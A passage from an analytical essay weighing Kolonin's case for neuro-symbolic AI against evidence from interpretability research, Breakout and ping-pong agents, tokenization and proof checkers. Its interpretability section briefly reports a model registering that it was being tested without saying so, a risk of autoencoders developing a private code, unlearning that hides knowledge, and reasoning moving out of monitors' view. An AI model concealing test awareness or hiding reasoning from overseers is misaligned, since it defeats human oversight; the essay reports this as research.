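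A good average can hide a weakness in an uncommon situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also noted that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the recorded miles were driven with an older version. The same objection applies to Kolonin's alternative, since a check before use would also have to be repeated after every update.

A third problem is that building a record takes time, and somebody bears the risk meanwhile. If a system fails fatally with probability $p$ at each decision, the chance of no failure in $N$ independent decisions is about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. To be reasonably sure that a system kills fewer than one person per million decisions, one therefore needs about three million decisions without a death. Waymo could collect much of its early experience with a human ready to take the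 wheel. A record is much harder to get for decisions that people cannot easily reverse or supervise, such as releasing a weapon, and Kolonin's demand for a check beforehand is more convincing there.

The second premise is too strong as a general rule, though. California will lift its restriction on Waymo when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is a test of the cars' behavior, and the state has not asked to inspect their networks.

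### How much of a neural network people can read

The third premise has support from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that nobody knows in any detail why a generative AI system picks one word over another or occasionally makes a mistake. Researchers have since found ways to interpret parts of such systems, including some that matter for safety.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

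Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not said so in its answers. This is the kind of check before use that Kolonin wants. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so in principle the two copies could develop wording that works as a private code and misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods.

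Other researchers study a network's individual units, or neurons. Many had given up on this because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the confusion came mostly from fixable faults in early networks and in the tools for studying them. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a network became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the whole network will do.

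Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses for single neurons. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. In models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked such a model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. This supports Kolonin's view that good behaviour is not enough, but counts against the claim that nobody can look inside a model.

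The amount of material to search is another obstacle. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the searching. It used a language model with about nine billion parameters, small by current standards, and a tool that breaks the activity in one of the model's layers into 131,072 "features", many of which match a recognisable concept. An agent had to find the best feature for a given concept, such as text in Portuguese, by writing sample texts and seeing which features responded. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6.

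The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, scoring 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that change the model's output when amplified, scoring at best 31.5 against 57.8. This matters for trust because a feature may respond to medical text but have little influence on the model's medical advice. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

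Two leading laboratories have scaled back the goal closest to Kolonin's. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, and now gives more attention to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Turning internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

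Another reason Lindsey gives for urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes about its own decisions may therefore become a less useful way to explain them as models improve.

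Kolonin's third premise is true if checking means reading everything a network has learned, but not if partial checks count, since these already find real problems before release.

### Whether anyone can check a very large knowledge graph

Anyone who knows the subject can read a single entry in a knowledge graph and judge whether it is true, but a large graph is hard to check this way because it has so many entries. At one minute each, a million entries would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of working time. A billion would take over 8,000 years. Some entries, such as those for polling places, would go out of date in the meantime.

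Reading entries one at a time also misses what they imply together. Ten thousand rules form about 50 million pairs, and any pair may lead to a conclusion that nobody intended. A program can search for contradictions if the logic is simple enough, but it won't detect omissions. If a graph correctly records that penicillin treats an infection but has no entry for the patient's allergy, recommending penicillin on that basis is dangerous even though every statement in the graph is true.

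Errors are still easier to trace and correct in symbolic knowledge. A logical system can list the exact statements behind a conclusion, and a person can correct the faulty one without retraining the system. No current method does this reliably for a large neural network. For a limited subject that changes slowly, such as the permitted doses of a few hundred drugs, experts could plausibly check the whole graph before use, so the fourth premise holds there. The premise is doubtful for a graph large enough to cover what a language model covers.

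Checking the graph also leaves the rest of the system unchecked. In one design that Kolonin found promising in late 2021, neural networks process sounds and images, and a logical system makes the decisions. A car built this way could have a readable rule against entering a closed lane, but would still enter one if its neural network failed to recognise the cones.

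## The neuro-symbolic systems Kolonin proposes, and what the experiments show

Kolonin calls the car's design "vertical" when neural networks recognise the cones and a readable rule decides how the car responds to them. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed this kind of design before Kolonin's essays, with a neural "back end" that turns raw sensor data into symbols and a symbolic "front end" that learns which actions bring the most reward.

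Kolonin's other design, which he calls "horizontal", stores the same knowledge in both a neural network and logic, and translates between them. He proposed it as an approach to general intelligence in *Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Experiential Learning in Discrete and Functional Environments* (2022). Experts could read what the network has learned by translating it into rules, and could teach it something new by translating rules into weights. If the translation works, this design would meet his objections more fully than the vertical one, which leaves the perceiving network as opaque as before.

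The 2021 slides list Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* beside the vertical design. By 2026, Kolonin and Krykov were using Kahneman's two systems to explain the horizontal design, with a transformer as System 1 and a knowledge graph as System 2. According to Kolonin's 2024 essay, System 1 learns slowly but answers quickly, while System 2 takes in new information quickly but needs time to reason about it. For example, an experienced driver brakes without thinking. If the driver hears that a bridge is closed, they can use that fact at once but need time to work out another route. A hybrid would use whichever system is faster or more reliable in a given situation.

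### Turning a rule into a network and back

Kolonin's horse example shows the translation at its easiest. The rule (Hooves AND Tail) AND ((White AND Black) OR Brown) becomes the network below if every unit has a threshold of 1, which the slide leaves unstated. Each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each unit outputs 1 when the condition in its brackets holds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
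u_1 &= [\,0.5\cdot\text{hooves}+0.5\cdot\text{tail}\ge 1\,]\\
u_2 &= [\,0.5\cdot\text{white}+0.5\cdot\text{black}\ge 1\,]\\
u_3 &= [\,1.0\cdot u_2+1.0\cdot\text{brown}\ge 1\,]\\
\text{horse} &= [\,0.5\cdot u_1+0.5\cdot u_3\ge 1\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

A brown horse passes because $u_1$ and $u_3$ are both 1. A white horse fails because $u_2$ and the final sum both reach only 0.5. Zebras and brown cows pass. Anyone who reads the rule can spot these mistakes without testing it on examples, which is a good argument for readable knowledge.

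Going from a trained network to a rule is harder, because training rarely produces such neat weights. Suppose a trained unit has weights of 0.6 for hooves, 0.5 for a tail and 0.3 for a mane, again with a threshold of 1. If every feature is simply present or absent, the unit fires exactly when the rule "Hooves AND Tail" is true. But a network usually works with degrees. If tall grass hides most of the hooves and their input drops to 0.4, the sum is 0.24 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.04, and the unit still fires. The rule fails in this case because it counts the hooves as absent and leaves out the mane's small contribution.

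Keeping every detail can make the rule unreadable instead. For example, if a unit fires when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are on, a list of the smallest combinations that fire it would have 352,716 entries. A person could shorten the list to "a majority of inputs", but only after noticing the pattern, and units in large language models have thousands of inputs.

Kolonin and Krykov are more optimistic. They cite "tensor logic", a language by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that can express both neural networks and symbolic logic, and propose that an agent could convert either kind of model into the other. They also note that reducing the precision of a network's weights to a single bit each produces an ordinary logical network. A common language makes conversion possible, but it doesn't make the result short, and single-bit weights would discard details like the mane.

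The evidence is better for the other direction, from rules to networks. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) describes ProLoNets, in which an expert's decision tree sets the structure and starting weights of a network. For a cart that balances a pole, the expert's rule might be to move left if the cart is right of centre and otherwise to move right. The network starts with this skill and improves on it through reward. After this training, the expert's rule no longer describes the network, and finding out what it has learned is hard again.

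### Ping-pong with objects and with pixels

Kolonin's ping-pong agent plays against a wall, moving its racket left or right or leaving it still. It gets positive feedback for hitting the ball and negative feedback for missing. It remembers which situations and moves led to which feedback, and prefers those that ended well.

The agent learned the game from two kinds of input, one that named the objects (for example, "ball at the top left, racket at the left") and one that listed individual pixels. Kolonin gives 50 epochs (rounds of training) for a grid of 2 by 6 cells and 1,000 for a grid of 6 by 8. If the agent needed all those rounds, four times as many cells took twenty times as much training, which would suggest that the method scales poorly to larger screens.

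The agent learned about equally fast from objects and from pixels, but learning from objects took far less computation. In late 2022 Kolonin wrote that the pixel version was too slow for a physical device. He concluded that a system should first learn to recognise the basic elements of its environment, then use them to learn behaviour. Delaying the reward lowered accuracy by roughly 10–15%.

This is good evidence that an agent learns more easily when it is given objects instead of pixels. Kolonin defined both kinds of input in advance, so the agent did not discover the ball among the pixels. It used the same explicit memory for both, so the experiment involved no neural network and no transfer of knowledge between a network and logic. In the slides, Kolonin calls the step from pixels to objects a challenge.

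The agent learns through what Kolonin calls "global feedback". When feedback arrives, the agent changes the value of every step since the previous feedback by the same amount. Q-learning, the more common method, passes credit back gradually from later steps to earlier ones. Global feedback is simple and fast, but if the agent makes nine good moves and then misses the ball, all ten moves lose value. In 2021 Kolonin found that negative global feedback could make learning impossible in some cases. Kolonin and Krykov confirmed this in 2026 and explained that punishment discouraged the agent from trying anything new. When they gave positive feedback more weight, the agent learned under all the conditions they tested.

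### Breakout

*Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) extends the method to the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The agent stores its experience as a graph. Each link leads from the last two situations to the next one, and records how often that transition happened and how useful it was. The graph uses two situations because one doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The agent looks up its current situation, or a very similar one, and follows the most useful link. A person can trace any move back to the experience behind it.

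In the best results, the agent averaged 196 points after 41 million frames of play on an ordinary laptop. DQN, an early neural system for Atari games, averaged 168 after 50 million frames, and an expert human player averaged 31. Later neural systems reached the maximum score of 864.

But the results depended heavily on the random seed, the starting number that fixes a program's random choices. Kolonin tried 30 seeds, and the average score over the first 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30 points. He then tuned the settings on the best seed and kept it among the three he used for longer runs. The 196 points therefore show what the method can do in a lucky run, but are weak evidence of how it typically performs. The comparison with DQN is also uneven, because a hand-written program found the ball and paddle and gave Kolonin's agent only their horizontal positions, while DQN learned from the raw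 pixels. Kolonin acknowledges that this may be an unfair advantage.

Another result from the same paper is more relevant to Kolonin's complaint that language models stop learning. A program that knew the rules first played 100 games, averaging 553 points, and Kolonin stored its experience in a graph. An agent that used this graph without learning further averaged 544. When the agent could also learn from positive feedback as it played, it averaged 839 and improved rapidly within the first ten games. The agent learned during use, without a separate round of training, though the result comes from a few runs of one game.

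### Finding words and putting them in order

Kolonin's remedy for hallucination would be far more useful if a program could build the knowledge graphs it needs, which people still build by hand. He has worked on an early step in automating this, finding the words in raw text without a dictionary.

Kolonin and Ramesh (2022), in *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning*, used "transition freedom", the number of different characters that can come after (or before) a piece of text. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", but almost any letter can follow a space. Their program reads the text in both directions and marks a boundary where the freedom rises sharply. They tested it on 100 short financial passages in three languages and compared it with a method that looks words up in a dictionary. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with a reference program.

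| Text | Transition freedom | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| English without spaces | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Russian without spaces | 0.26 | 0.72 |

For English and Russian, the reference program splits text at spaces and punctuation. The nearly perfect scores therefore mean that the method learned that spaces and punctuation separate words. That is a real achievement for a program that starts with no knowledge of the language, but the last two rows show that it learned little about the words themselves. Kolonin and Ramesh chose the best settings for each language by comparing results with the reference answers, so the method was not entirely unsupervised.

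In 2024 Kolonin described this kind of splitting as a way to get the initial symbols for a knowledge graph. He also mentioned a study that derived categories of concepts and basic grammatical relations from already well-structured text. These steps aren't enough to build a graph, because a program that has found the words "penicillin" and "allergy" still has to determine how the two are related, and somebody has to check whether the relations it proposes are true.

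Ramesh and Kolonin (2021), in *Natural Language Generation Using Link Grammar for General Conversational Intelligence*, generated sentences using Link Grammar, a readable dictionary that lists the kinds of links each word can form with words to its left and right. Their program takes a shuffled set of words and returns the orders in which the links fit. With a grammar of 42 words, it returned the right sentence in all 92 tests, and in 62 of them it returned no other. With the full English dictionary, it returned the right sentence alone in only 8 tests, several candidates including the right one in 57, and more than 25 candidates in 27.

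The full dictionary did worse because it allows many more uses of each word. Given the words of "mom wants dad to join the company", the program also returned the version with mom and dad swapped. Both sentences are grammatical, so grammar alone can't show which one the speaker meant. Language models are good at such choices because they use the context, so a hybrid could use the grammar to list the possible sentences and a neural network to choose among them.

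### The project with Sber

Kolonin's most ambitious proposal comes from a joint project between Novosibirsk State University and Sber, a large Russian bank. It combines four methods:

- Logical-probabilistic inference learns rules with probabilities and chains them together. If poor nutrition weakens the immune system and a weak immune system raises the risk of infection, the program can infer that poor nutrition raises the risk of infection.
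- Probabilistic formal concepts are groups of features that predict one another, such as the weight, smoothness and smell of an apple.
- The task-driven approach describes a goal, and a measure of success, in the vocabulary of the field.
- The theory of functional systems, from the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, supplies the learning. The system predicts the result of an action, compares it with what happened and adjusts its rules.

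Vityaev, Kolonin and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Principles Programming*, give the mathematics. A rule says that if conditions $H_1,\dots,H_k$ all hold, then so does $C$. Its probability is the share of cases meeting the conditions in which $C$ is also true:

$$\eta=\frac{\nu(H_1\wedge\dots\wedge H_k\wedge C)}{\nu(H_1\wedge\dots\wedge H_k)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the probability of the statement in brackets. A condition stays in the rule only if it raises $\eta$. To recognise an object, the program starts with the features it observes, adds features that the rules predict and removes those that the rules contradict. It stops when no further change would make the set more consistent, and this stable set is the concept.

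Vityaev and colleagues tested this on 12 digit shapes, with 30 unlabelled copies of each. The program found 12 stable sets, one for each shape. But the copies were identical, so the experiment didn't test whether the program could handle smudges or handwriting. The program also needed 55,089 rules, which would take a person more than 900 hours to read at a minute per rule.

The applications are mostly sketches. *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming* (Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that prepares a diagnosis for a psychotherapist. In an imaginary session, the chatbot first suspects that a client who has lost a job is blaming themselves. When the client denies this, it changes the diagnosis to catastrophising, the habit of expecting the worst. For a sales application, the paper reports real data on 2,784 social network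 users, whom the method sorted into 21 types. One type was married women living in their home town who put family first. Kolonin and colleagues suggest that such types may help predict which offers a customer will accept, but the sorting does not test this. In 2024 Kolonin wrote that the project had shown how to build decision-making systems, but it had produced a detailed design with measured results for only small parts of it.

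### Whether logic is cheap or slow

Kolonin recommends symbolic methods partly because they need few computing resources, yet System 2 reasoning is supposed to be slow and resource-intensive. He raised this paradox himself in 2024. He argued that the human brain runs logic on top of associative machinery, much as a language model does when it writes out a chain of reasoning, but that a computer can run logic directly, which could be much more efficient.

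He is right about single steps. A computer needs very few operations to apply a rule to a fact, while a large language model performs billions to produce one word. But much of the computation in logic goes into deciding which step to take. If ten rules apply at every point and a proof takes 12 steps, there are $10^{12}$ possible chains. Better algorithms can shrink such a search, as the 3-SAT result showed, but running logic directly on the hardware only makes each step faster. Symbolic models can also need a lot of memory. Kolonin and Ramesh could not test longer character sequences in Chinese because their models exceeded 32 gigabytes of memory.

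A neural network can help by guessing which steps are promising. If it narrows ten choices to two at each step, the 12-step search shrinks from a trillion chains to 4,096. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry works similarly. A language model suggests extra points or lines to draw in a geometry problem, and a symbolic program derives the consequences. Narrowing the search is a better argument for hybrids than the fact that logic takes little computation, because it explains why logic needs the network.

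### Small tests and larger systems

Kolonin's definition of general intelligence requires complex goals in complex environments. His experiments cover ping-pong, one Atari game, a dozen digit shapes and splitting text into words, mostly with inputs people had prepared for the purpose. They show that some parts of the design can work, but not that the parts work together or that the design would scale. A more informative test would be a single agent that learns several unfamiliar games from the screen, with rules that people can read afterwards and a neural network for perception. Kolonin plans to try other environments and to replace the hand-written vision program with one that learns.

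Larger hybrids already exist. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list AlphaGeometry and language models that run code as examples, though they note some debate about whether a code interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. If it does, many AI agents of 2026 are neuro-symbolic, and their success supports Kolonin's general preference for hybrids but gives little support to his own methods, which these agents don't use.

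Belle and Marcus also cite work from 2022 to argue that language models reason unreliably about mathematics, a claim that the mathematical results of 2026 have made out of date. They are more cautious about the hybrids, which they consider probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

### A language model with a proof checker

Belle and Marcus also count AlphaProof as neuro-symbolic. In this system, also from DeepMind, a language model guides a search for proofs in the proof checker Lean. The model can still hallucinate a convincing step, but Lean will reject it, so the mistake slows the search without ending up in the finished proof.

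This arrangement, in which the network generates a result and logic is used to check it, fits neither of Kolonin's designs well. It also challenges his view that people can trust an AI system only if they can check what it has learned before they use it. A mathematician can trust a proof that Lean has accepted even if the model that produced it is opaque.

That trust covers only the statement that Lean checked, not the model's next unproved claim. The proof also doesn't reveal what else the model has learned or why it tried one idea before another. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If somebody had typed "two" instead of "three" for the number of variables allowed in each 3-SAT condition, Lean would have accepted a proof about a much easier problem that computer scientists solved decades ago.

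Some knowledge leaves the network this way, because a finished proof is explicit. People can study it, and other programs can build on it. Developers can also move knowledge back into the network by rewarding a model during training for proofs that pass the check. This resembles the two-way transfer of the horizontal design, but it happens one theorem at a time, and what the model has learned about which ideas are worth trying stays in its weights.

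Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. A program could check every prescription against a graph of permitted doses and catch a tenfold overdose, but nobody can write a complete formal definition of the right treatment for a particular patient.
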